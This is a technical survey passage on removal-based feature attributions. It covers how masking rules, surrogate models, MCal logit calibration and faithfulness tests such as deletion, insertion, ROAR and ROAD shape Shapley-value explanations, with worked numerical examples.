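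People expect an attribution to reflect what the model has learned from its data. Suppose an analyst trains BERT on a sentiment dictionary to label single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. Every explanation compares the word's score with the score for the mask token alone. No training example contained that token, so the sentiment data did not determine its score. That score depends largely on design choices, such as the type of network and the regularisation settings, and on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.

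In a hypothetical example, two copies of a classifier trained with different seeds both score the one-word input "superb" at 0.95, but one scores the mask token at 0.50 and the other at 0.90. With only one feature, the Shapley value is the word's score minus the mask token's score. The value for "superb" is therefore 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because they convey something other than what people expect them to.

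If a long review has three masked words, the remaining words still largely determine its score. But Shapley values also depend on coalitions in which most of the text is absent. In the extreme case of a one-word text, masking that word hides the entire input.

Hase and colleagues also found that ordinary models can be oddly confident about fragments. On SNLI, which has the same task as e-SNLI, they used random search to find fragments of 5% to 50% of the tokens that best preserved BERT's original answer. BERT was on average 1.5 percentage points *more* confident on these fragments than on the full text. After training on partial inputs, BERT was 15.4 points less confident on the best fragments the same search found.

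### Training with random gaps

Counterfactual Training adds a second copy of every example to each training batch. The copy has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets.

A masked copy of a review can keep the original label even when it has lost the decisive words, because the model learns how often each label goes with the words that remain. Suppose only "The film was" remains, and 60% of the training reviews that leave this fragment are positive. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Its average over these reviews is lowest when the model predicts "positive" with a probability of 0.6. In their study of vision transformers, Covert and colleagues prove that, in general, the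 best possible model under random masking outputs the probability of each label given the present features.

The result covers only coalitions that can occur in training. Covert and colleagues choose the number of present patches uniformly at random, then choose the patches. This matches the Shapley formula's equal weighting of coalition sizes. Hase and colleagues train on complete texts and on texts with half or fewer of their tokens, but nothing in between. About half the weight in a Shapley calculation falls on coalitions in that gap, where the model has to interpolate.

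To see how much training on partial inputs helps, Hase and colleagues first tested models without it. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on the film reviews of SST-2, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured accuracy under five removal rules. Every rule removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy came from the rules. Blocking attention and inserting the mask token gave the highest accuracy. For BERT on film reviews, zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. Averaging over substitutes from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule, perhaps because the language model's predictions are poor when many tokens are missing at once.

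They then used Counterfactual Training on BERT with SNLI, separately for each rule except the substitutes, which would have taken too much computation. Accuracy on partial inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between rules almost disappeared. The largest difference they mention is 2.2 points, between blocked attention and zero embeddings with 80% of the tokens absent. After a model is trained with a stand-in, the stand-in marks a token as absent, and its original meaning hardly matters.

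Accuracy is only a proxy here, since two rules could give equal accuracy but different attributions. Hase and colleagues also say they cannot guarantee that the training removes all influence of the random seed.

### Fitting a surrogate

Masked training produces a new model. To explain an existing model f, an analyst can instead fit a surrogate g. Frye and colleagues did this for tables and handwritten digits, and Covert and colleagues for vision transformers, starting from a copy of the classifier. The procedure runs f on a complete image, picks a random coalition of patches, runs g on those patches alone, and adjusts g to bring its prediction closer to that of f. The loss is the KL divergence between the two predictions, averaged over images and coalitions:

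$$\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\sum_y f_y(X)\,\ln\frac{f_y(X)}{g_y(X_S)}\right]$$

Here $f_y$ and $g_y$ are the probabilities that the two models give to class y.

To find the best g, fix the present patches $x_S$. Many complete images could contain them, and f may give each a different prediction, but g has to give one prediction for all of them. The logarithm splits into ln f minus ln g, and the part with ln f doesn't depend on g. Averaging the rest over the images that contain $x_S$ leaves

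$$-\sum_y \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_y(X)\mid X_S = x_S\bigr]\,\ln g_y(x_S)$$

With two classes and an average prediction of a for the first, this is −a ln g − (1 − a) ln(1 − g). Its derivative is zero when g = a. The same holds for any number of classes, so the optimum is

$$g^*(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

This is the value function of the conditional rule. Suppose the patches that are present fit two equally common scans, to which the model gives tumour probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 (invented numbers). The part of the loss that depends on the surrogate g is 0.611 if g outputs the average, 0.7. It rises to 0.693 for an output of 0.5 and to 0.765 for 0.9.

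A well-trained surrogate therefore treats a masked feature as unknown, rather than as black, grey or empty. It averages the original model's predictions over the plausible values of the masked features, in a single run and without generating those values. A model trained from the start with random masking averages over the labels instead.

Frye and colleagues used squared error instead of KL divergence, which has the same optimum. Over ten repeated fits on the drug-use data, the standard deviation of the error was 0.0002 for their surrogate and 0.0007 for their generative model. The surrogate also needed roughly a tenth as many model runs to reach the same precision. But every new model needs a new surrogate, whereas one generative model can serve all models trained on the same data.

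The symbol for an absent feature still matters if it can also occur in the data. If a patch of zeros means "absent", the surrogate can't distinguish a patch that really consists of zeros from an absent one, so that patch gets a Shapley value of zero, as with any fixed baseline. Blocking attention to absent patches avoids this. Frye and colleagues avoided it by marking absent features with −1, a value that never occurred in their data.

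### Removing patches from a vision transformer

Covert and colleagues tested how well different removal rules work with and without this extra training. They used three data sets: ImageNette, which has ten classes of everyday photographs; MURA, which has X-rays of bones and joints labelled normal or abnormal; and Oxford-IIIT Pets, which has 37 breeds. The classifiers were vision transformers that divide each image into 196 patches.

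They tested five ways of hiding patches from the original classifiers: blocking attention before the softmax, blocking it after the softmax, setting patches to zero, setting token embeddings to zero, and replacing patches with random ones from other images. They also fine-tuned two surrogates for each data set, one with blocked attention and one with zeroed patches. Then they removed random patches and measured the KL divergence from the original classifier's prediction for the full image.

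With fewer than 25% of the patches absent, the divergence rose only slightly under most rules. The differences were smallest on ImageNette, where the objects are large and a few missing patches hide little. Above 25%, the predictions of the classifiers without fine-tuning, including those with blocked attention, diverged increasingly from the originals. The two surrogates did best at every level of removal, with nearly identical results. Accuracy on the true labels followed a similar pattern.

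Even a perfect rule would have a nonzero divergence, because removing patches removes information. The expected divergence equals the distance from the conditional rule's prediction plus a constant that is the same for every removal rule. The test therefore ranks the rules by how close their predictions are to the conditional rule's. This favors the surrogates, because they were trained on the same quantity.

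The 25% threshold suggests that a transformer not trained on partial inputs is adequate for methods that remove a few patches at a time. But most of the weight in a Shapley calculation falls on coalitions that remove more than 25% of patches, where removal rules used without such training become less reliable.

Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation. The surrogates trained for 50 passes through the data, twice as many as the original classifiers. Covert and colleagues then trained a third network, ViT Shapley, to predict the surrogate's Shapley values in a single run. Training it took about 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for MURA. KernelSHAP needed roughly 120,000 model runs per image to reach the same accuracy. ViT Shapley's estimates had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with fully converged values for the class being explained. Its heatmaps are approximate in two ways, because the surrogate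 approximates the classifier's conditional averages and ViT Shapley approximates the surrogate's Shapley values.

### Correcting the outputs with MCal

An analyst who can reach a model only through a company's programming interface cannot retrain it. Sridhar and colleagues propose a much cheaper remedy, MCal, which leaves the model alone and adjusts its logits, the class scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. If z is the list of logits for a partial input, MCal replaces it with

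$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

For m classes, W is an m × m matrix and b is a vector of length m. For a brain-scan classifier with four classes, W and b together contain only 20 numbers.

To find W and b, Sridhar and colleagues collect pairs of inputs, one complete and the other with some features absent. They minimise the cross-entropy between the corrected prediction for the partial input and the class that the model predicted for the complete one. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, and the corrected logits are linear in W and b. The loss is therefore convex in W and b, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Runs of 5,000 steps took no more than five seconds.

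The guarantee covers only this loss and corrections of this form, not missingness bias itself. Sridhar and colleagues minimise cross-entropy instead of that bias because the bias is measured by counting predicted classes, which gives no gradient to follow.

In the invented tumour scan, the classifier's output was 0.3 instead of 0.9 with the tissue blacked out, and 0.1 with the tumour absent. With two classes, such a correction can work on the log-odds, which are −0.85 for an output of 0.3 and −2.20 for 0.1. Multiplying them by 3.26 and adding 4.96 changes the output of 0.3 to 0.9 and leaves 0.1 unchanged. If the complete scan keeps its output of 0.9, the Shapley values return to 0.8 for the tumour and 0 for the tissue.

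This works because the classifier still gave the scan with a visible tumour a higher score. If the black patches had lowered both outputs to 0.1, no formula applied to the logits could separate the two scans. Sridhar and colleagues say missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the output, since a linear correction was enough in their tests, but they accept that it may be harder to correct in some kinds of model.

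The bias depends strongly on how much of the input is absent, so the paper recommends fitting a separate calibrator for each of several removal rates and using the one fitted at the rate closest to the input's. In a Shapley calculation, adding a feature to a coalition lowers the removal rate, so v(S) and v(S ∪ {i}) may come from different calibrators. A feature that doesn't change the logits could then still change the value and receive credit.

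Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) study a related fault in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. They find that models' confidence systematically fails to match their accuracy on the altered inputs that explanations use. MCal is instead meant to correct the systematic shift towards particular classes.

### Tests of MCal

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical data sets. For three sets of images, they blacked out patches and used a vision transformer. For two sets of exam questions, they replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS" and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model. For three tabular data sets, they replaced values with column means and used XGBoost. The table gives the missingness bias (lower is better), averaged over removal rates, for chest X-rays (CheXpert) and breast tumour measurements.

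| Data | No correction | Retraining on partial inputs | Built-in handling of gaps | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.009 |
| Breast tumours | 0.102 | 0.006 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |

"Built-in handling" means attention masking for the transformer and XGBoost's own treatment of missing entries for the table. Compared with filling in means, XGBoost's treatment doubled the bias on the breast tumour data and also increased it on a table of fetal heart measurements. A likely reason is that XGBoost uses gaps in its training data to learn which branch a missing value should follow. If the training rows are complete, the model can still accept missing values, but it hasn't learned how to handle them.

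Changing the fill had mixed effects. On the X-rays, using the data set's mean colour reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.097. For the breast tumour table, Sridhar and colleagues describe both the uncorrected model and the alternative fill as mean imputation, but report a bias of 0.102 for one and 0.144 for the other. Their description doesn't explain the difference.

Retraining beat MCal on brain scans, where it had the lowest bias, at 0.0007. MCal's advantage elsewhere seems to come largely from having a separate calibrator for each removal rate, while the retrained model had to handle all rates. A single calibrator usually did worse than retraining. The separate calibrators also helped on the exam questions, where a placeholder word stood in for absent features.

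The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker. On brain scans, Sridhar and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP explanations with and without a single calibrator. With the calibrator, the model's confidence on the highest-ranked patches alone was closer to its original confidence. But the calibrator is trained to push predictions for partial scans towards the original prediction, so it might have this effect on any set of patches, whatever their ranking. Removing the highest-ranked patches also lowered confidence less with the calibrator. Sridhar and colleagues count this as robustness, but Hase and colleagues take a larger fall on the same measure to mean that the explanation found the features that mattered.

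In a case study with GPT-4o mini, calibration gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine) in a question whose answer choices included a drug that can cause it. That makes medical sense, but the model may have relied on other words, and Sridhar and colleagues say the result needs further testing.

### Whether the attributions describe the deployed model

All three remedies are open to the objection that they explain something other than the model in use. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) illustrates this problem with a random forest trained to predict the scores of an essay-scoring system from observable features of the essays. The system is built on the language model DeBERTa, but the SHAP values explain the forest. They are relevant to DeBERTa only as far as the forest reproduces its scores, so the researchers checked this before interpreting them.

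A surrogate for partial inputs is easier to defend than the forest, because it takes the same features as the original model and estimates a quantity defined by that model, the average of f over inputs that share the present features. Like the samples in KernelSHAP, it is a means of calculation, and its errors are estimation errors. An analyst can measure its loss on new data and compare its outputs with those of f on complete inputs. The analyst can use the loss to tell which of two surrogates is better, but rarely to tell how close the better one is to perfect, because the lowest possible loss is usually unknown.

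A drawback of this defence is that the attributions contain no information about how f itself responds to missing features or unusual combinations of feature values, because the procedure runs f only on complete, realistic inputs.

Hase and colleagues criticise the use of a separate model to evaluate explanations, because it may not behave like the model doing the task. They propose deploying the model trained on partial inputs, so that the explained model and the deployed model are the same. Covert and colleagues also trained a classifier directly with random masking, so they needed no surrogate, and ViT Shapley again scored best among the explanation methods they compared. Training the deployed model this way answers the objection most directly, but the developer must plan for explanations before deployment and accept a possible small loss of accuracy.

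*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) gives a limit on how far explanations can differ when the analyst explains a retrained model but the old one stays in use. Suppose the two models' outputs differ by at most ε on realistic inputs. Under the conditional rule, each coalition's value is an average over such inputs, so it also differs by at most ε. Marginal contributions, and therefore Shapley values, differ by at most 2ε. Under the marginal rule or a fixed baseline, the same bound requires the models to agree to within ε on unrealistic inputs as well.

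The guarantee is weak for images. If ε is 0.01, each attribution can change by up to 0.02. When the attributions for 196 patches sum to 0.9, their average is less than 0.005, so a change of 0.02 could rearrange the heatmap. The bound also assumes exact conditional averages and depends on the largest difference between the models on any realistic input, but an analyst can check only a sample of inputs. Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative.

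A surrogate can also give credit to a feature that the model never uses. In the example of f = x₁ with an exact copy x₂, the surrogate has to output 1 when it receives only x₂ = 1, so it learns to use x₂ although f does not. Even a perfect surrogate would do this, because it follows from the conditional rule. The credit is appropriate for measuring the information a feature carries about the prediction, but the marginal rule is better suited to finding which inputs the model responds to. With masked training, the deployed model itself learns to use x₂ when x₁ is absent, so the credit describes something the model can do, though not something it does on complete inputs.

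Another objection to MCal is that its training target remains "tumour", the prediction for the complete scan, even when black patches cover the whole tumour. This seems to teach the calibrator to predict a tumour without evidence, which would make removing the tumour look unimportant.

As with the review cut down to "The film was", the calibrator receives only the logits, and a scan whose tumour is masked may have much the same logits as a healthy scan with patches missing. If 100 masked scans have similar logits and the model predicts "tumour" for 30 of them when they are complete, the best corrected probability for the whole group is 0.3. The loss rewards a confident "tumour" prediction only where the logits still contain some evidence of a tumour. However, a linear correction may be unable to produce the right probability for every group.

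The reply also leaves a problem with MCal's training target, which is the class the model picked, regardless of the model's confidence. If the model gives a tumour probability of 0.6 to every complete scan in some group, the conditional rule assigns the group 0.6, but MCal's target is 1. Its corrected outputs estimate how often the model would decide "tumour", so attributions based on them are on a different scale from the model's own probabilities. Training towards the full probabilities, as a surrogate does, would remove this mismatch, and the loss would still be convex.

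## Whether faithfulness tests can choose a removal rule

Many of the experiments on baselines, fills and mask tokens score an explanation by removing the features it ranks highest and measuring how far the model's output falls. Researchers call these faithfulness tests because they are meant to measure how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour. The tests need a removal rule of their own, so an analyst who wants to compute Shapley values with both grey patches and blurring, then keep whichever scores better, must first decide how the test will remove features.

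### Deletion and insertion scores

The two most popular scores, deletion and insertion, come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). To compute the deletion score, the tester removes an image's pixels from most to least important and plots the probability of the predicted class against the share removed. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better, because removing the pixels that matter should make the probability fall quickly. For the insertion score, the tester starts with an empty canvas and adds the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

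Petsiuk and colleagues used different fills for the insertion and deletion scores. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the image, because the classifier might label an oval region on a plain canvas a balloon. For deletion, they used a constant colour, because they wanted the prediction to drop quickly and a classifier can usually infer what a small blurred patch contained. This is an odd reason to choose a fill, because a quick drop is a good sign only if lost information causes it, and a strange-looking image can also cause one.

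### The test has a baseline too

In an invented example, the model f = x₁ + 3x₂ outputs 7 for the input (4, 1). The table shows the output as a test deletes the two features in each order, with each of two test baselines.

| | Test baseline (0, 0) | Test baseline (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete x₁ first | 7, 3, 0 | 7, 6, 3 |
| Delete x₂ first | 7, 4, 0 | 7, 4, 3 |
| Shapley values with the same baseline | 4 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

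Deleting x₁ first makes the model's output fall faster when the baseline is (0, 0), but deleting x₂ first does so when it is (3, 0). Shapley values computed against (0, 0) rank x₁ first, and those computed against (3, 0) rank x₂ first, so each set scores better on the test that uses its own baseline.

The same is true of every linear model. Deleting feature i lowers the output by w_i(x_i − b_i), regardless of which features have already been deleted. If there are d features, the one deleted k-th lowers the last d − k + 1 points on the curve, so the area under the curve is smallest when the largest drops come first. Since w_i(x_i − b_i) is also the feature's Shapley value under the baseline b, ranking features by the Shapley values that use the test's own baseline gives the smallest possible area. Pham and colleagues found the same bias in text, where each version of their test gave better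 scores to explanations that removed words in the same way as the test.

### Eleven baselines and one network

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) explained a ResNet-50's predictions on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs with over 15 attribution methods, then scored the explanations using 11 test baselines. Some baselines were constant colours, such as black or the data set's mean. Others added noise, shuffled the pixels or scrambled the image's frequencies. The methods' ranking on the deletion test depended so heavily on the baseline that a researcher could make a favoured method look good by picking a suitable baseline.

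Insertion rankings were much more stable, but that may not make insertion the better test. To explain the stability, Picard and colleagues measured each altered image's distance to the nearest training image, using the network's internal features instead of raw pixels. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to the training data.

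Insertion starts from an image that is all baseline, so a method scores well if the pixels it ranks highest quickly make the image recognisable to the network. This favours much the same methods whichever baseline is used. The stable ranking may therefore reflect how the network handles strange images more than which pixels its original prediction depended on. Insertion rankings were also somewhat less stable in a vision transformer, and deletion rankings were as unreliable as before.

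Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, had already preferred deletion because it stays closer to the original image. They also noticed that maps that concentrate importance on a small area tend to score well on deletion, while spread-out maps tend to score well on insertion. A method's score can therefore depend partly on how concentrated its maps are.

Picard and colleagues report that, for linear models, if the test sets deleted features to zero, the best order is by w_i x_i, which is how four common methods (occlusion, RISE, integrated gradients and gradient × input) rank features. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted feature, they report that the best order is by the weight w_i alone, from highest to lowest, as in saliency (the plain gradient).

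The proof of this second result has a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 raises a feature by ½ on average, so adding it to a feature with a large positive weight raises the output. In the example above, adding noise to x₂ first raises the expected output from 7 to 8.5 and then to 9, while starting with x₁ raises it to 7.5 and then to 9. Saliency starts with x₂, so it gets the worse score. It would be the best method if the noise lowered the features. The paper's main point still holds, because the best order depends on the weights alone when noise is added and on the weights times the values when features are set to zero.

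### Looking for a neutral test baseline

Picard and colleagues want a test baseline to remove information without making the image unfamiliar. They measured removal by how far the network's class scores shrank. Among the existing baselines, those that removed more information also produced more unfamiliar images, and none did both well. Many also weren't neutral, because the network often still predicted some class with confidence when the baseline filled the whole image.

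Filling the gaps with a generative model doesn't solve the problem, because the generator can put back what the test deleted, like the dog's snout in the earlier example. It can also add evidence. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it and the test deletes the dog, the generator may paint more snow in its place. Picard and colleagues also show a case where two explanations get the same deletion score, although one selects scattered random pixels and the other a structured region, because the generator restores much the same picture from both.

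Their own proposal is a separate baseline image for each network. They search for an image that produces activations of zero in the layer before the last:

$$\min_{\varphi}\; \bigl\| f_{\ell}\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\bigr) \bigr\|^2$$

The term r is the average strength of each spatial frequency in the data set's images, φ sets how the frequencies line up, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the two into an image, and $f_{\ell}$ gives the activations. Keeping r fixed gives the image some of the statistics of a photograph. The baselines for nine networks looked very different, which supports the idea that no single image is empty for every network.

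This baseline offered a better compromise than existing ones between removing information and keeping the input familiar to the model. Its design partly explains this result. If the last layer receives only zeros, its class scores are just its fixed bias terms, so the baseline will do well on a measure based on the size of those scores. The bias terms can also differ between classes. A deletion test with this baseline would still favour explanations that use the same baseline, at least in a linear model.

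### Forty versions of the same test

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tried to make the score less dependent on the fill. They ran 40 versions of the test on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five fills, four region counts and two differently trained ResNet-50s. In each version they deleted regions in two orders, most influential first and least influential first. Deleting the least influential first produces the same images as inserting the most influential first, but in the opposite order.

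The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods when the most influential regions were removed first, and 23 when the least influential were removed first. In one comparison of three methods, integrated gradients ranked first when the most influential regions were filled in from random training images, and last when they were filled in by a diffusion model (a kind of image generator).

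Blücher and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how a random order performs. With a harsh fill, deleting regions at random already makes the output collapse, so a good ranking can hardly make it fall faster. With a gentle fill, there is little room to do better than random when the least influential regions go first. Their symmetric relevance gain subtracts one area from the other:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{area (least influential first)} - \text{area (most influential first)}$$

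A random order always scores zero on average because its result cancels out. With this score, the 40 versions gave only 7 rankings, which differed only in how they ordered neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

When Picard and colleagues tried the score with 12 methods and 10 baselines, the rankings still depended on the baseline. They think the earlier study found more agreement because it left out baselines that remove a lot of information. The linear example shows why subtraction can't fully remove this dependence. With the test baseline (0, 0), the output after the first deletion is 3 if the explanation ranks x₁ first and 4 if it ranks x₂ first, a difference of +1. With (3, 0), the outputs are 6 and 4, a difference of −2. Subtraction cancels the effect that a baseline has on every ranking alike, but here the baseline also changes which feature matters more.

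Blücher and colleagues also tested Shapley values computed with four different fills, using 25 regions per image. This comes closest to the experiment an analyst would run to choose a removal rule. The table shows how far each explanation scored below the one that used the same fill as the test, in thousandths of a point of symmetric relevance gain. The random colour is drawn from the image itself, and inpainting uses the Telea algorithm, which SHAP's image masker also offers.

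| Fill in the explanation | Test fills with mean colour | With a training image | With a random colour | With inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 65.2 | 6.6 | 70.1 |
| Training image | 1.0 | 0 | −1.5 | 47.6 |
| Random colour | 10.6 | 60.9 | 0 | 62.1 |
| Inpainting | 43.5 | 72.4 | 35.8 | 0 |

The fill that matched the test won three of the four tests and narrowly lost the other. Mean imputation beats inpainting by 0.044 when the test uses the mean colour, but loses to it by 0.070 when the test uses inpainting. The training-image fill has the best average over the four tests, but the winner could change with a different set of fills, for example if a second inpainting algorithm replaced the random colour.

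The scores are more useful for comparing Shapley values with other methods. In the inpainting test, even the worst-matched Shapley values scored 0.40, compared with 0.35 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network's layers, and 0.23 for integrated gradients. The choice of fill seems to dominate comparisons between removal rules, but Blücher and colleagues reasonably take these results as evidence that it doesn't dominate comparisons between methods.

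They also propose a way to rate fills without using an explanation. They remove random regions of the image and record how much probability the network still gives to the original class. The diffusion model got the highest ratings. In a vision transformer, the output and the internal features of the remaining patches were also very close to those obtained by dropping the removed patches' tokens. This similarity is a good argument for diffusion fills, because dropping tokens adds no artificial pixels. The rating alone is weaker evidence, since a generator that restored the whole photograph would get the best possible rating.

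### Retraining the model

Another approach is to train the network on images that already contain the fill. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposes a test of this kind, called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). The tester computes attributions for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the mean of each colour channel. The tester then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger loss of accuracy indicates a better explanation.

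Hooker and colleagues showed that the test can mislead if the model isn't retrained. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar fill rather than from lost information. They also built a data set with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the useless ones first. When they removed features in that order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the worst possible ranking look good, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began removing the informative features.

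However, retraining changes what the test measures. The new network can rely on pixels that the old one ignored, so its accuracy shows how much information about the label is left in the data. Suppose the model is f = x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. If the test removes either feature, the new model can use the other and lose no accuracy. ROAR therefore can't distinguish a ranking that correctly puts x₁ first from one that puts the unused copy first. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy, and suggest testing at several levels of removal to reveal it. This shows when the last copy has been removed, but not which copy the original model used.

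### When the holes give away the answer

A retrained network can also learn from the pattern of removed pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so the test covers it with grey. The retrained network can then infer the answer from the position of the grey patch, so accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

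They measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, by training a network on the masks alone. The masks show where the removed pixels were but contain none of the image's colours. With masks from one explanation method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the complete images.

Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, makes the holes harder to find. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with direct neighbours counting twice as much as diagonal ones:

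$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

Where the neighbours are missing too, the method solves all the equations together. It then adds a little random noise, so that a network can't detect removed pixels by their exact fit to the formula.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, removing the most important pixels first and then the least important first. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the model, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With noisy linear imputation, the correlation rose to 0.61. The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary, because the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 in one removal order and from 0.09 to 0.94 in the other. Their version without retraining, ROAD (RemOve And Debias),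 took less than 1% of the time of ROAR, which retrains the model.

These are large gains in consistency, but ROAD still fills holes from their surroundings, much as inpainting does. The inpainting test in the table favoured Shapley values that used inpainting by 48 to 70 thousandths, and ROAD may well have a similar bias.

Both tests also give better scores to smooth attribution maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred maps before using them to choose which pixels to remove. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD, even though it uses only the map itself and so can't add information about the network.

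The likely reason is that a large hole destroys more information than scattered dots do, because a missing pixel's neighbours usually contain much the same information. Song and colleagues removed half of the pixels from a set of bird photographs, without using any explanation to choose them. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. If a test compares Shapley values for small patches under one removal rule with those for large superpixels under another, the difference in results could therefore come from the size of the holes rather than the quality of the rules.

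### What a test can settle

A faithfulness test can show that an explanation fails under a stated removal rule, even when people disagree about what "absent" means. For example, an explanation computed with black patches should at least identify regions that matter when blacked out. It fails if blacking out its highest-ranked regions lowers the output no more than blacking out random ones.

A slightly worse score is much weaker evidence, because even exact Shapley values don't always give the best deletion order. They average each feature's effect over all coalitions, while a deletion test removes features in only one order. In an invented example, f = 0.8·x₁x₂ + 0.3·x₃, all three features equal 1, and both the explanation and the test use a baseline of zeros. The Shapley values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. Deleting in that order gives outputs of 1.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. Deleting x₃ second gives 1.1,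 0.3, 0 and 0, which is a better score, because x₂ has no effect once x₁ is gone.

Sometimes the application determines which removal rule a faithfulness test should use. If a factory's sensors report zero when they break, the deployed model will receive those zeros, so a deletion test that replaces readings with zero shows which sensor failures would change its output most. Another option is to test explanations on data where the right answer is known, as in Frye and colleagues' outlier experiment, where the researchers knew which five features made a point unusual.

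Where neither is available, the score can't be used to choose the removal rule. The manager in the revenue example could run one deletion test with zeros and another with the average product, and each would give a better score to the explanation that uses the same baseline, so the manager would still have to decide which comparison to make.

### Scores and the people who read the explanations

Even if faithfulness tests can't define absence, they might still predict which explanations people will find helpful. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked this with the same 37 reviewers who found the mean baseline clearer than the zero baseline. Only five of them were professional fraud analysts. The study also covered six other removal rules. "Counterfactual" replacements come from altered cases that get a different result from the model, and "filtered" ones come from real rows whose model output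 falls in a chosen range. In the table, clarity is relative to the average explanation and confidence is relative to no explanation, with 1 meaning no difference.

| Replacement for absent features | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Odds of "clear" | Odds of greater confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Means | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
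| Uniform draws | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal rule | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each column drawn independently | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional rule | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

Zeros had the best deletion score and filtered rows had the best insertion score, but reviewers found these two the most confusing. They found independent draws the clearest, although this method tied for the worst insertion score. The differences in deletion scores are small compared with their margins of error, and if the test also replaced removed features with zeros, that choice would explain part of the zero baseline's lead.

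Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also analysed individual cases, adjusting for case difficulty and reviewer experience. None of the standard measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although many researchers assume that shorter explanations are easier to use. The screen showed only the four highest-ranked features in every case, which may have hidden some of the benefit of a short explanation.

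The scores could still measure faithfulness, since an accurate account of a complicated model may well be confusing. Clarity and confidence are also poor measures of usefulness, and none of the eight versions reliably made reviewers' decisions more accurate.

The confidence results need particular care because the two versions that raised reviewers' confidence the most also most often showed them the wrong top feature. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained a network to predict the Shapley values for each version. The network agreed with a much slower reference calculation about the most important feature 90% of the time for zeros, 63% for the conditional rule and 53% for counterfactual replacements.
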